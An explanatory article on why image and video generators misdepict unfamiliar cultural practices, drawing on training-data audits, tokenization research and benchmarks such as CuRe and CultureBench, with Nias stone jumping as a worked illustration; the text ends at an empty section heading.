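# Why image and video generators depict unfamiliar cultural practices poorly

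## What goes wrong, and how image and video generators work

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. A text-to-video model produces a short clip, sometimes with sound. The results often look like photographs or real footage, but they are much less dependable when the prompt names a cultural practice. A cultural practice is something the people of a culture do, such as a ritual, dance, game or greeting, as distinct from their material culture, which is the food, clothing and buildings they make. A picture can look real and still show the wrong action, or clothes that nobody wears on that occasion. Such a picture lacks cultural faithfulness, which means accuracy in showing the practice as people of that culture know it.

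Children in Indonesia play a hand game like rock-paper-scissors, called "elephant ant man" in English. Two players each put out a finger at the same moment, using the thumb for the elephant, the index finger for the man and the little finger for the ant. The elephant tramples the man, the man steps on the ant, and the ant runs up the elephant's trunk and tickles it to death. A photograph of the game shows people holding out their hands. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025), which tests image generators on 576 activities from 16 countries, includes a generated picture of the game with elephants in it.

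The prompts in that test followed a fixed template, "A photorealistic photo of [activity] in [country]", with no explanation of the rules. The six models were released between 2023 and 2025, and a newer one may well get this game right. The elephants match the words of the prompt but have nothing to do with the game those words name. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text, was even higher for the elephants than for a correct picture.

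### From prompt to picture

A generator learns almost everything it can draw from captioned pictures, typically hundreds of millions or more, most of them from the web. The caption may be the text that accompanied the picture on its page or a description that another model wrote.

The text encoder is the part that turns the prompt into numbers. It cuts the text into whole words or fragments of words and converts each piece into a long list of numbers, adjusted for the words around it. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand, on a separate collection of text or captioned images. Its output, $c$ for short, is all that the rest of the system receives of the request. (Some products put a language model in front that expands or translates the prompt first, so that $c$ encodes a text the user never wrote.)

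The picture itself comes out of noise. In training, the program takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. A neural network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and predicts the direction from picture to noise, $\varepsilon - x_0$. Training adjusts the network over a huge number of examples to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two of the six models in the elephant study, use this method on a compressed version of the picture to save computing time. Both belong to a family called diffusion models. Older models in the family mix in the noise using a different formula and usually predict the noise itself, with much the same effect.

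To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static at $t=1$ and runs the network again and again, often a few dozen times. Each run gives a predicted direction $v(x_t, t, c)$, and the program moves a small step $\Delta$ the other way:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta \, v(x_t, t, c)$$

The early steps set the broad layout, such as where the figures stand and roughly how they are posed, and later steps fill in the cloth, skin and lettering.

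Because training minimizes squared error, when many different training pictures could lie behind the same noisy mixture, the best prediction is an average over all of them, $E[\varepsilon - x_0 \mid x_t, c]$. Near $t=1$ almost any picture could lie behind the noise, so the average depends almost entirely on $c$. If $c$ identifies a particular game, the average is over pictures of that game. But if, for a rare practice, $c$ conveys little more than "Indonesia, people, photograph", the average is over everything in the data that fits that description, and the later steps turn it into a sharp picture of something common. Nothing in the procedure makes the picture blurrier when the request is obscure, which is part of why these errors are so easy to miss.

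Most systems of this kind also deliberately amplify the prompt's effect. They compute one prediction with the prompt, $v_c$, and one without it, $v_\varnothing$, and then use $v_\varnothing + w(v_c - v_\varnothing)$ with a weight $w$ above 1. This makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, but it also amplifies whatever distinguishes pictures with "Indonesia" in the caption from other pictures, so it plausibly reinforces stereotypes.

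Some recent systems generate images differently. OpenAI described the image generator it built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive. Such a model produces an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the earlier pieces, much as a language model produces a sentence. Other designs combine the two methods. All of these systems learn from pictures paired with words, so they all have trouble with a practice that hardly appears in the data.

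Video generators usually remove noise from a whole block of frames together, so the noise has a time axis as well as a height and a width. The network has to keep a person's face and clothes the same from frame to frame and put the movements in the right order. Getting the order right requires cultural knowledge. A still picture of a Chinese wedding may only need to show a couple in a plausible pose, but a clip of the tea ceremony has to show them kneeling before the parents, serving the tea and receiving red envelopes. *CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) breaks the ceremony into these steps in its test of seven text-to-video models. Four of the seven also produce sound, so their music or chanting has to fit the occasion too.

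### Five kinds of failure

In substitution, the generator depicts a familiar thing in place of the unfamiliar one in the prompt. Han and colleagues describe a Nigerian wedding scene in which the attire and ceremony come out generic, so the result is recognisable as a wedding but not as a Nigerian one.

Blending is when a generator mixes neighbouring cultures or depicts the dominant one in place of the others. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh closely and who looked at images from four models of the time. One of the three broad failures that came out of the discussions was that images of South Asian subjects defaulted to whichever culture already dominates. The study could not estimate how often this happens, because each participant looked at images for only four or five prompts.

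A hallucination is an element in the image that does not belong to the practice or the culture at all, such as the elephants. For chatbots, the same word means a made-up statement. Malakouti and colleagues found another case in a picture of gumboot dance, where the dancers wore fur leggings. South African miners developed the dance in rubber boots.

Exaggeration is subtler because the exaggerated element does belong to the culture. Indonesians do wear batik, a patterned cloth, but generated scenes of Indonesian meals contain more of it than real photographs do. Richer countries are exaggerated too. By the same measure, cuckoo clocks are overrepresented in generated scenes of German meals, and cowboy hats in those of American celebrations.

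In the last kind of failure, the setting is right but the action is wrong. Han and colleagues give their graders the example of an Ethiopian greeting in which people touch shoulders. A video fails if it shows two Ethiopians in a suitable place greeting each other in a generic way. This may be the hardest failure for outsiders to catch, because they tend to check the clothes and buildings, which are correct.

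The five kinds of error overlap. For example, a handshake in place of the shoulder greeting is both a wrong action and a substitution. The distinctions are still useful because different errors need different repairs, so an editing tool that can delete an unwanted elephant can't fix a missing gesture the same way.

### An illustration: stone jumping on Nias

On Nias, an island off the west coast of Sumatra in Indonesia, young men run at a stone structure taller than most of them and leap over it. Locals call the jump *fahombo* or *hombo batu*. According to the Nias Heritage Museum's *Nias Customs*, it was originally part of an initiation into adulthood and warfare, and warriors could use the skill to clear the defensive wall of an enemy village in a surprise attack.

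The jump is an illustration and not a test result. The details below describe the real practice, and the faulty pictures after them are imagined. A faithful depiction would need most of the following:

- A stone structure of the right size. The museum gives a height of 1.8 to 2.2 metres, while Pratiwi and Kuswanto (2024), in *Exploring Physics Concepts on the “Fahombo” Stone Jumping Tradition in Nias Tribe*, give 2 to 2.5 metres and a thickness of 40 centimetres. It narrows slightly towards a flat top. A much smaller stepping stone stands in front of it. Wijayanti, Kuswanto and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of the motion of Hombo Batu jumping in Nias*, put the gap between the two at 90 centimetres and the stepping stone's height at 35 centimetres on the runner's side and 50 on the far side.
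- A run-up of about 18 metres, slow at first and then as fast as the jumper can manage.
- A take-off from the stepping stone, not from the ground. The jumper pushes off with one foot and swings both arms up from behind his body, fists clenched.
- An airborne posture. At the highest point the body is bent and turned to one side, with the hands drawn in. On the way down both legs stretch forward, and he lands standing, on bare ground. He must clear the stone completely: as Seasia's *On this Indonesian island boys become men through a stone jumping ritual* (2026) explains, any contact makes the jump a failure.
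- The dress of a Nias warrior, and bare feet. The traditional man's waistcoat is black, sometimes with yellow or red ornament, and those three are the island's colours.
- Onlookers in a village setting. Pelzer, in *A close up of a jumping stone near houses, Bawomataluo, Nias, Indonesia*, photographed one such stone in 1965, right beside the houses. Indonesia's Ministry of Social Affairs' *Nias Stone Jump Tradition, Global Local Wisdom* describes the jump as a show for tourists as well as a traditional event, so modern clothes in the crowd are no mistake. The jumper himself is always male.

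Both physics papers are based on YouTube footage, and Wijayanti and colleagues used only one clip of one jump. The papers' measurements differ from each other and from the museum's. Many villages in the south of the island have their own stone, which probably explains some of the variation. These differences hardly matter for judging a picture, because a knee-high boulder is far below the defensible range of 1.8 to 2.5 metres.

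A generated picture of the Nias stone jump could show any of the five failures. An athlete arching backwards over a bar onto a mat would be substitution. This is a plausible error, because Wijayanti and colleagues also compare the jump to the athletics event, before pointing out that the Nias jumper has no mat and lands on his feet. A Balinese temple gate behind the stone would be blending, since "Indonesia" in a prompt covers both Nias and Bali, an island more than 2,000 kilometres away with a different culture. Malakouti and colleagues found Balinese gates among the elements exaggerated in pictures of Indonesian celebrations. A saddle on the stone would be hallucination. Exaggeration would be giving every man in the crowd the metal moustache that the museum lists among the adornments of Nias warriors.

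A picture could also get every object right, including the stone, the houses and the waistcoat, but show the young man climbing over the stone or standing on top of it with his arms raised. It would then show a failed jump, or no jump at all.

A still image only has to get one instant right, while a video has to connect the run, the push, the flight and the landing. The flight lasts only 1.23 seconds by Wijayanti and colleagues' calculation. A generated video that shows the jumper gliding over the stone without pushing off the stepping stone leaves out the action that makes the height possible.

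### What "unfamiliar" means

Stone jumping is familiar to Indonesians, who had a picture of it on their old 1,000-rupiah note. Bawomataluo, the village where Pelzer took the photograph, has been on UNESCO's tentative list since 2009, and RRI's *North Sumatra Pushes for UNESCO Recognition for Bawomataluo Village* (2026) reports that the province is now preparing the full dossier. For a generator, though, a practice is unfamiliar when it is rare or badly labelled in the training data.

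Being rare in the training data is not the same as being non-Western. A village custom in rural Spain may be as rare in the data as one on Nias, and Chinese New Year is not rare. In the study by Malakouti and colleagues, raters in Brazil and Nigeria gave pictures of their own countries' practices higher marks than raters in France and Spain gave theirs, although the Western countries still scored higher on average.

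Bad labelling is a separate problem from rarity. The *chundan vallam*, the long snake boat of Kerala in southern India, races in front of large crowds every year, so photographs of it can hardly be scarce. Yet when *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) tested a simple prompt with the local name in Roman letters, many of the images had very little to do with the boat. This is probably because most of the photographs have other captions, such as "snake boat", "boat race", "Kerala holiday", or the name in Malayalam script. Stone jumping has the same problem. It has at least three names, and a generator can't learn any of them from a photograph captioned only "Nias, day 4".

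## How rare practices are in the training data

Most of the large open image-text collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. A program finds the images on these pages and pairs each one with its alt text, the short description that a page's author can attach for people who cannot see the image. A filter then removes duplicates, harmful material and pairs whose text seems to have little to do with the image. LAION, the collection behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion, was built this way, and researchers can still search a cleaned release called Re-LAION.

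A practice can go missing at any of these steps. People may never have put pictures of it on the open web, the filter may have removed them, or their captions may not name the practice.

### Which countries the pictures come from

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took captions containing any of 20 everyday terms, such as "house", "road" and "wedding dress", from Re-LAION and two other collections. They used a language model to match the place names to countries. Among English captions that named a place, 48.0% named one in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Only 3.8% named one in Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and 1.8% named one in South America.

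The language of the caption changes the picture a good deal. These are the shares for Re-LAION alone, in per cent of the captions with a place name:

| Continent | English | Spanish | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
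| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

South America does much better in Spanish, as one would expect. None of these languages helps Africa.

A country's share of the English captions correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.84), but much less with its number of internet users (0.34) or its population (0.26). This may be because people with something to sell take the trouble to label a picture and say where it is. Many of the sample captions are advertisements, for example for a rented flat in Toulouse or a hired car with a driver in Vadodara. Village rituals rarely get such captions unless they draw tourists.

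These figures have two large gaps. About 55% of the Re-LAION captions name no place (86% for wedding dresses), and nobody knows how those pictures are distributed among places. Basu and colleagues left out festivals and food because these take different forms in different cultures. The shares for cultural practices could be more or less lopsided than those for houses and roads.

### What the filter throws away

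Web data is skewed by language even before it is filtered. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 billion image-text pairs assembled at Google DeepMind with no filter for language or quality. English made up 35.4% of the pairs and Japanese 8.8%. Hindi, which has several times as many speakers as Japanese, made up 0.27%, Swahili 0.046% and Telugu 0.036%.

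Filtering usually makes rare practices even rarer in the training data. According to *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), image-text pairs in English are about a third of a random web crawl but a majority in popular training collections such as DataComp. Curators usually keep the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP model rates as the best matches. CLIP was trained mostly on English captions, so an accurate caption in Telugu can get a low rating and be filtered out.

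Translating all the captions into English probably wouldn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of five billion image-caption pairs. CLIP had selected one set, a second filter had selected another, and the third was a random sample of the English part of the raw web. The CLIP-selected set gave the best results on standard tests built around Western material, but both filtered sets did worse than the random sample on tests with pictures from around the world. Since the random sample was also in English, the filters must have removed something besides foreign languages. My best guess is that a filter trained on very few examples of the word *fahombo* can't match the caption to the picture, so it rejects the pairs from which a later model could learn the word.

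### Tourists and generic captions

Visitors take many of the pictures of poorly represented countries. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that visitors took about 47% of the pictures of such countries in YFCC100M, an older collection of 100 million items from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Flickr has an unusually large share of holiday pictures, so the figure may be lower in other collections.

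Visitors tend to see the public part of a practice, sometimes in a version meant for them, and they photograph the costumes and write their own captions. For example, a tourist might caption a photo of *adowa*, an Akan dance common at funerals in Ghana, "festival dancers, Ghana", where a local would write "adowa at my aunt's funeral". The tourist's caption gets the occasion wrong and leaves out the dance's name, so a model trained on it learns only to associate Ghana with festivals and dancing.

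Some datasets deliberately leave out names. For example, proper nouns were removed from the captions in CC-3M, a set of about three million image-caption pairs.

Developers increasingly have a model write new captions, because alt text is often short or irrelevant. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) prints several model-written captions, produced for an audit of the collection. The caption for a cricketer includes the name of the sport, the bat, the stumps and the batting stance. Another describes a person wearing "a long, striped garment that reaches the ankles", with yellow footwear. That description may be accurate, but local people would probably have a name for the garment. If captions like this replace the alt text, any local name it contained is lost.

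### How frequency relates to quality

In the early 2020s, researchers often credited models such as CLIP with "zero-shot" ability, meaning they could handle a concept without examples prepared for that task. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked how often the concepts had appeared in the training data. They listed 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also some actions, such as brushing teeth. For each one, they counted the training pictures whose caption mentioned it and in which an automatic image tagger detected it. They then compared the counts with the results of 34 models, 24 of them image generators.

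Each tenfold increase in how often a concept appeared in the training data went with roughly the same increase in a model's score on that concept. The pattern held when researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, so near-copies do not explain it. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the data. Cricket bowling was one of the rare concepts that generators drew incorrectly, even though hundreds of millions of people watch cricket.

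The evidence is weaker for generators than for recognition models. The main graph for generators plots an aesthetic score, an automatic estimate of how attractive people would find a picture. An attractive picture of the wrong dance could score well. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for image-text alignment and human ratings, but they did not test cultural faithfulness.

A small example shows what the relation implies. Suppose that a generator's score for a practice, out of 100, depends on the number $n$ of training pictures labelled with its name:

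$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10}(n), \qquad a = 10,\; b = 12$$

The constants are invented, and so is the scale.

| Labelled pictures | Score | Extra pictures needed for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | |
| 1,000 | 46 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 70 | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82 | 900,000 |

A practice with 100 labelled pictures scores 34 and one with a million scores 82. Every step is worth 12 points, because multiplying $n$ by ten adds exactly 1 to its logarithm:

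$$b\log_{10}(10n) - b\log_{10}(n) = b = 12$$

The first 12 points require 900 pictures, compared with 900,000 for the last 12. Adding 900 pictures of the common practice would raise its score by less than 0.005 points.

Captions matter as much as the number of photographs. Suppose the collection holds 10,000 photographs of the rare practice, but only 100 have its name in the caption. If the other photographs don't contribute to the score, adding the name to their captions would raise it from 34 to 58.

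The formula describes an average over many concepts, so the score for a particular practice may be far from the predicted value. The formula also fails at the extremes, since zero has no logarithm and the predicted score would pass 100 at about 32 million pictures.

### What later work changed

Wang and colleagues compared models trained once on 100 billion different image-text pairs with models trained ten times on 10 billion pairs, using the same amount of computation. The extra variety made no significant difference on Western-centred tests. Accuracy on common things seems to level off rather than keep rising in a straight line. But accuracy at identifying the country where a household item was photographed rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Accuracy at naming the items and landmarks improved much less, by at most 1.3 percentage points in the largest model. These were all recognition models, so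 the results apply to generators only by analogy.

Rege and colleagues counted how often the names of 300 cultural items appear in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and asked people from the relevant countries whether the generated pictures looked like the item named. They compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which runs from -1 to 1. It was 0.59 for food and 0.40 for celebrations, but only 0.10 for architecture and 0.04 for art. Many of the buildings and artworks hardly appear in the captions, so there is little difference in frequency to rank them by. The figures are rough because each group had only 50 items. Still, the correlation for celebrations indicates that frequency matters, along with many other factors.

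Basu and colleagues found a case that frequency in the training data cannot explain. Stable Diffusion 1.3 drew Indian cars as old and dilapidated, even though India is well represented in Re-LAION and the dataset's real photographs of Indian cars are varied.

### China, India and the closed collections

Chinese practices can help distinguish a general bias toward the West from an effect of the amount of training data. Malakouti and colleagues use a United Nations grouping that places China in the Global South, the developing economies, along with Nepal and Nigeria. Generators should depict Chinese practices about as badly as Nepali ones if they simply favour the West, but better if quality depends on the amount of training data.

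*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* counts 1.78 million pictures with China in the alt text, more than for any other country, and 1.59 million for India, which ranks fourth. China's rank is somewhat inflated because American captions often name a town or state instead of the country, and "China" probably appears on many product pages. Fewer than a quarter of the China pictures show a person, compared with 38% of the India pictures, so a country's total is a poor guide to how many of its pictures show people doing something.

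A high score for China and low scores for other Global South countries would suggest that data volume matters more than whether a country is Western. The ratings that Rege and colleagues collected only partly fit this pattern. India ranked first of 64 countries, ahead of the United States, and Sweden ranked near the bottom, which a simple preference for the West does not easily explain. But China scored below Nigeria and Egypt, which data volume does not predict either. There were fewer than five items per country on average, so a few unusual results could change a country's rank considerably.

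All of the counts come from open collections. OpenAI and Google have not published the training sets of DALL·E and Imagen, which may include licensed photographs or other material with a different mix of countries. Indirect evidence suggests that closed collections have gaps similar to those in the open ones. The training sets of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are not public, yet their ratings for celebrations also rose with the counts from the older open data, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.30. These correlations do not show how many pictures of stone jumping a current product has trained on. Even an exact count would not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and fails to use it when the name appears in a prompt.

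## How the model reads the name of a practice

The text encoder has a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of words and word pieces called tokens. A common word like "wedding" normally has its own token, but the encoder has to split a rare name into fragments. *Fahombo*, for example, might become "fa", "hom" and "bo", though the split differs between encoders.

The fragments then pass through the encoder's layers. Each layer changes the numbers for a token based on other tokens in the prompt, which is how three meaningless fragments could together represent a jump over a stone. This only works if the name appeared often enough in the encoder's training data, and the name of a rare practice may have appeared only a few times or never.

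### Fragments, literal readings and commoner neighbours

Splitting a word into tokens does no harm by itself. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied how encoders handle words such as "pelican", which can be split into "pe", "lic" and "an". They encoded a whole prompt, kept the encoding of one token, replaced the rest with the encoding of blank padding and generated a picture. The token "lic" alone produced a pelican, while "pe" and "an" did not. Across 3,891 words and phrases in one version of FLUX, at least one token was enough to produce the thing named in 89% of cases. When no single token was enough, the full prompt usually failed to produce it too.

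An encoder can therefore represent the meaning of a familiar word in one odd fragment. Kaplan and colleagues excluded prompts with rare words from their data, so the 89% figure probably overstates how well the encoder handles names like *fahombo*.

Rare words seem to need more of the encoder's layers. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) stopped the encoder partway and generated pictures from its output at that point. In the model Deep Floyd, common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8 of 24. For the dik-dik, a small African antelope, early layers produced an animal of some kind, later layers produced a mammal, and usually only the top layers produced the right species. The encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked less gradually, and its first meaningful picture was already close to the final animal.

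The main analysis covered only prompts that produced a correct picture, and Toker and colleagues chose animals because the models could draw uncommon species but not uncommon objects. Still, the dik-dik example suggests why a model might draw a more common practice than the one requested. If the encoder gets only as far as "dance" or "West African dance", the image network receives no description of the particular dance in the prompt.

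The surrounding words can also change the meaning of a name. Kaplan and colleagues found that the prompt "a pool by a table" produced a billiard table, and that a prompt for a zebra standing near a bus station produced a zebra crossing. Such influence between separate items was fairly rare, appearing in about 11% of the pairs they tested. Much of it is harmless or useful, since a generator needs it to work out which meaning of "bat" the user intends.

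Names translated into English have the opposite problem from *fahombo*. "Elephant ant man" combines three common nouns with strong visual associations, and nothing in the prompt indicates to the encoder that together they name a hand game. "Stone jumping" could likewise produce someone hopping between rocks in a stream.

### What a category and a country add

Rege and colleagues built the CuRe benchmark to measure how much explanation a generator needs to draw an item correctly. The items come from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and cover architecture, art, celebrations, fashion, food and famous people. Each item has a name $n$, a category $c$ and a region $r$, so prompts for the same item can include more or less information.

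One item is *banku*, a Ghanaian food made from fermented dough, which the benchmark files under dumplings. Rege and colleagues show what happens as the prompt grows:

| Prompt | Attributes | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| An image of banku | $n$ | A bank |
| An image of banku, from Ghana | $n, r$ | A man |
| An image of banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana | $n, c, r$ | A generic dumpling |

Given only the name "banku", the generator apparently followed the spelling and produced a bank. Adding "Ghana" removed the bank but produced a person instead of a food. Adding the category "dumpling" produced food, but a Ghanaian would still not recognise it as banku, and automatic scores tended to overrate it. The English category may have been part of the problem, because banku is a smooth ball of cooked dough and "dumpling" covers many foods that look quite different.

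Extra information in the prompt doesn't always matter this much. DALL·E 3 drew *diyas*, small Indian oil lamps, correctly from "ceramic diyas". Given "jebena, from Ethiopia", it drew nothing resembling pottery, although a *jebena* is a clay coffee pot. When the prompt for an amphora by the Greek painter Hermonax also gave the category and country, the picture was closer to the real object but lacked the right details.

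CuRe turns these changes into a score by comparing generated pictures with each other. Let $I(n)$ be the picture made from the name and $I(c)$ the pictures made from the category alone, here "An image of a dumpling". For a prompt with attributes $a$, the similarity is

$$\phi(a) = \text{sim}\big(I(a), I(c)\big)$$

An image-recognition model converts each picture into a list of numbers, and $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. *Pierogi*, the Polish dumplings, score 0.83 from their name alone and banku scores 0.49. The next step is to add the category to the prompt and see how far the similarity moves:

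$$\Delta = 0.5 + \phi(\{n,c\}) - \phi(n)$$

The 0.5 only shifts the scale, so a value of 0.5 means the category made no difference. Suppose that adding "a type of dumpling" brought both foods to 0.85, an invented figure. Then $\Delta$ would be 0.52 for pierogi and 0.86 for banku. The larger value for banku would mean that the generator relied more on the category, so it probably had a weaker link between the name and the food.

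Two companion scores use the same idea. One averages how well the name-only picture matches the name and how well it matches a text giving the category, the region or both. The other pools four pictures from each of four versions of the prompt and averages the differences between all 120 pairs of the 16 pictures. Little variation suggests that the name alone already gave the model enough information.

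The similarity score can detect when a generator draws a bank instead of a food, but it can miss when the generator draws a similar food. A generator that drew a generic dumpling for the bare word "banku" would get a high $\phi(n)$ and a $\Delta$ near 0.5, just like one that drew pierogi correctly. Rege and colleagues also removed names with more than one meaning, such as "damper", which is both an Australian bread and a device that reduces vibration. That makes sense for a score without reference photographs, but it excludes names that generators are likely to misread.

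The five generators with a $\Delta$ score had nearly equal averages, from 0.557 to 0.567, when scored with one of the image-recognition models. CuRe's scores agree only loosely with human ratings, so the human ratings are the better guide. By those ratings, pictures made from the bare name improved very little despite years of progress in image quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant "slightly likely" and 3 "somewhat likely", Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 2.18, FLUX.1 2.25 and the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 2.53.

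### The case for unused knowledge

A generator may draw a bank when asked for banku because it has never learned what the food looks like, or because it has learned this but doesn't connect it to the name. If the knowledge is missing, it has to be added, usually with new pictures, but if the model already has it, a better prompt or a small adjustment inside the model might be enough.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Culture Fades* that models mostly have the cultural knowledge but it stays inactive. Their benchmark, CultureBench, contains 7,932 real images covering 15 language regions, including Arabic, Chinese, Polish and Turkish. Each image has two captions in the region's own language. The "noun-only" caption names what is shown, such as a traditional building, and the other adds a cultural modifier such as "Italian". In a noun-only Turkish prompt, the only cultural hint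 is the language itself.

Shi and colleagues expect such a prompt to produce a Turkish-looking building, which is debatable because a Turkish speaker may want a building somewhere else. Their measure, CultureVQA, uses two models that can interpret images, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign each generated picture to one of the 15 regions or label it unrecognisable. Random guessing among these 16 options would be right about 6% of the time.

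They probed two multilingual generators, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion. The table gives the percentage of pictures assigned to the intended region:

| Test | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Noun only | 23.05 | 21.65 |
| With a cultural modifier | 44.39 | 35.62 |
| With a modifier, selected neurons masked | 12.04 | 7.65 |
| With a modifier, random neurons masked | 42.45 | 33.04 |
| Noun only, selected neurons amplified | 30.06 | 33.91 |
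| Noun only, one layer trained | 32.66 | 36.63 |

In the first two rows, adding a word such as "Italian" nearly doubled accuracy in AltDiffusion and raised it by 14 points in PEA-Diffusion. The added word gave the models no new pictures to learn from, so they must already have contained at least some of the visual information.

Shi and colleagues then looked for the encoder layer where the modifier takes effect. In each layer, they measured the attention between cultural modifiers and their nouns, meaning the weights that set how much one token influences another. They subtracted the value for the matching noun-only prompts and averaged the differences over many pairs. The average difference peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion. But a noun-only prompt has no modifier to measure, so the method may only find the layer where any adjective interacts most with its noun.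 Running it with ordinary adjectives such as "wooden" would help test this.

Within that layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the layer's attention values as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. These features are what the paper calls neurons. Each feature $m$ gets a score

$$\text{WFS}(m) = f(m)\,\mu(m)$$

where $f$ is how often the feature is active on prompts with modifiers and $\mu$ is its average strength when active. Shi and colleagues kept the few highest-scoring features for each culture and dropped any that also responded strongly to noun-only prompts.

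Masking means switching these features off. In PEA-Diffusion, it cut accuracy with modifiers from 35.62% to 7.65%, close to random guessing. Masking the same number of random features left accuracy at 33.04%, so the selected features clearly matter. But deleting the word "Italian" from the prompt would only have lowered accuracy to the noun-only level of 21.65%. Masking lowered it much further, so it either removed cultural cues that come from the language itself or damaged the pictures enough to make their culture hard to identify.

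The repair without any training turns the same features up. If $z_m$ is the activation of a selected feature $m$ for one word of the prompt, the amplified value is

$$z_m' = (1+\lambda)\,z_m$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. All the other features keep their values. The autoencoder then converts the result back into attention values, and generation continues as usual. With $\lambda = 6$, an activation of 0.2 becomes 1.4. PEA-Diffusion's noun-only accuracy rose from 21.65% to 33.91%, nearly what it reached with the modifier in the prompt. Amplifying random features gave 21.04%. The paper gives its chosen $\lambda$ as 6 in one place and 7 in another. In a separate comparison, accuracy peaked at 35.92% with a value of 7 and dropped to 32.61% with 8.

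The other repair inserts a small trainable module into the sensitive layer and leaves the rest of the model alone. If $h$ is the layer's output, the module changes it to

$$\tilde{h} = h + g\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)\big)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the small matrices that training adjusts, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $g$ keeps the size of the correction stable. Training ran for 2,000 steps, with one example per step. Each step compared the picture generated from a noun-only prompt with the real photograph from CultureBench and adjusted the matrices to reduce the difference between their pixels. This gave the best noun-only result, 36.63%.

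### Whether the knowledge is really there

The argument is fairly convincing for broad regional style. Shi and colleagues also used the same culture-neutral English prompt while activating the features for China, Japan, Italy, Germany or Ukraine in turn. The pictures took on visibly different styles, which the generator could not have produced if it had never learned them.

The trained layer is weaker evidence, because it learned from new photographs of the cultures in question. On 100 captions from outside CultureBench, amplification raised PEA-Diffusion from 15% to 22% and AltDiffusion from 15% to 20%, while training raised them to 35% and 32%. A seven-point gain is only seven pictures, but the larger gains from training suggest that it supplied something amplification couldn't.

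Amplification also can't create a missing signal, because it multiplies the activations of the selected features. It can strengthen a faint signal, but activations of zero stay at zero. If *fahombo* activates no features related to Nias or jumping, no value of $\lambda$ will help.

Even when the prompt named the culture, the judging models placed fewer than 45% of the pictures in the right region. Their own errors are unlikely to explain most of the misses. They picked the one of four real photographs that matched a culture 91.57% of the time, against 94.18% for human experts, though that task is easier than placing a generated picture among 15 regions. The generators had probably not learned some of what they needed, or had learned it too weakly for the word "Italian" to bring it out.

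The two probed generators are also old. Shi and colleagues ran only the noun-only test on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which scored 25.13% and 14.83%, and did not search them for sensitive layers. A generator with a different encoder needs a new search. Some generators now use a general language model as the encoder, which may represent rare names quite differently.

For cultural practices, the biggest difficulty with CultureVQA is that its judges say which region a picture seems to come from, not whether it shows the named practice. The published examples include a metal box and a silver milk jug. A picture of two men in kimono playing chess would probably count as Japanese, even if the prompt had asked for shogi, a Japanese board game with different pieces. More traditional costume might even raise the score. In a separate study, fifty people gave the corrected pictures 77.6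 for cultural relevance, against 60.4 for the next best method, but they too judged how well the pictures matched a culture rather than a named action.

Shi and colleagues call their claim a hypothesis and do not say that individual neurons cause cultural content. Their results support the idea that generators have unused knowledge of how Italian or Chinese things tend to look, but do not show whether they have similar knowledge of a specific practice such as stone jumping.

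CuRe comes closer to that question because it starts from specific names. If a longer prompt produces the right image, the generator could already draw the thing and only the link to its name was weak. Banku failed even when the prompt gave its category and country, which suggests that the generator lacks the knowledge, or at least that an ordinary explanation can't draw it out. Few of CuRe's items are actions, so an equivalent test for *fahombo* would need to describe the run, the take-off and the clearance without using the name. Success would mean that the name was the problem, but failure would be harder to interpret because generators can also struggle to combine familiar elements into an unfamiliar movement.

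One half of the system can also have knowledge that the other lacks. An encoder trained on text may have had articles about stone jumping in its training data, while the image network's training data included no labelled photographs of it. The encoder would then produce a distinctive code that the image network has never learned to draw.

### The language of the prompt

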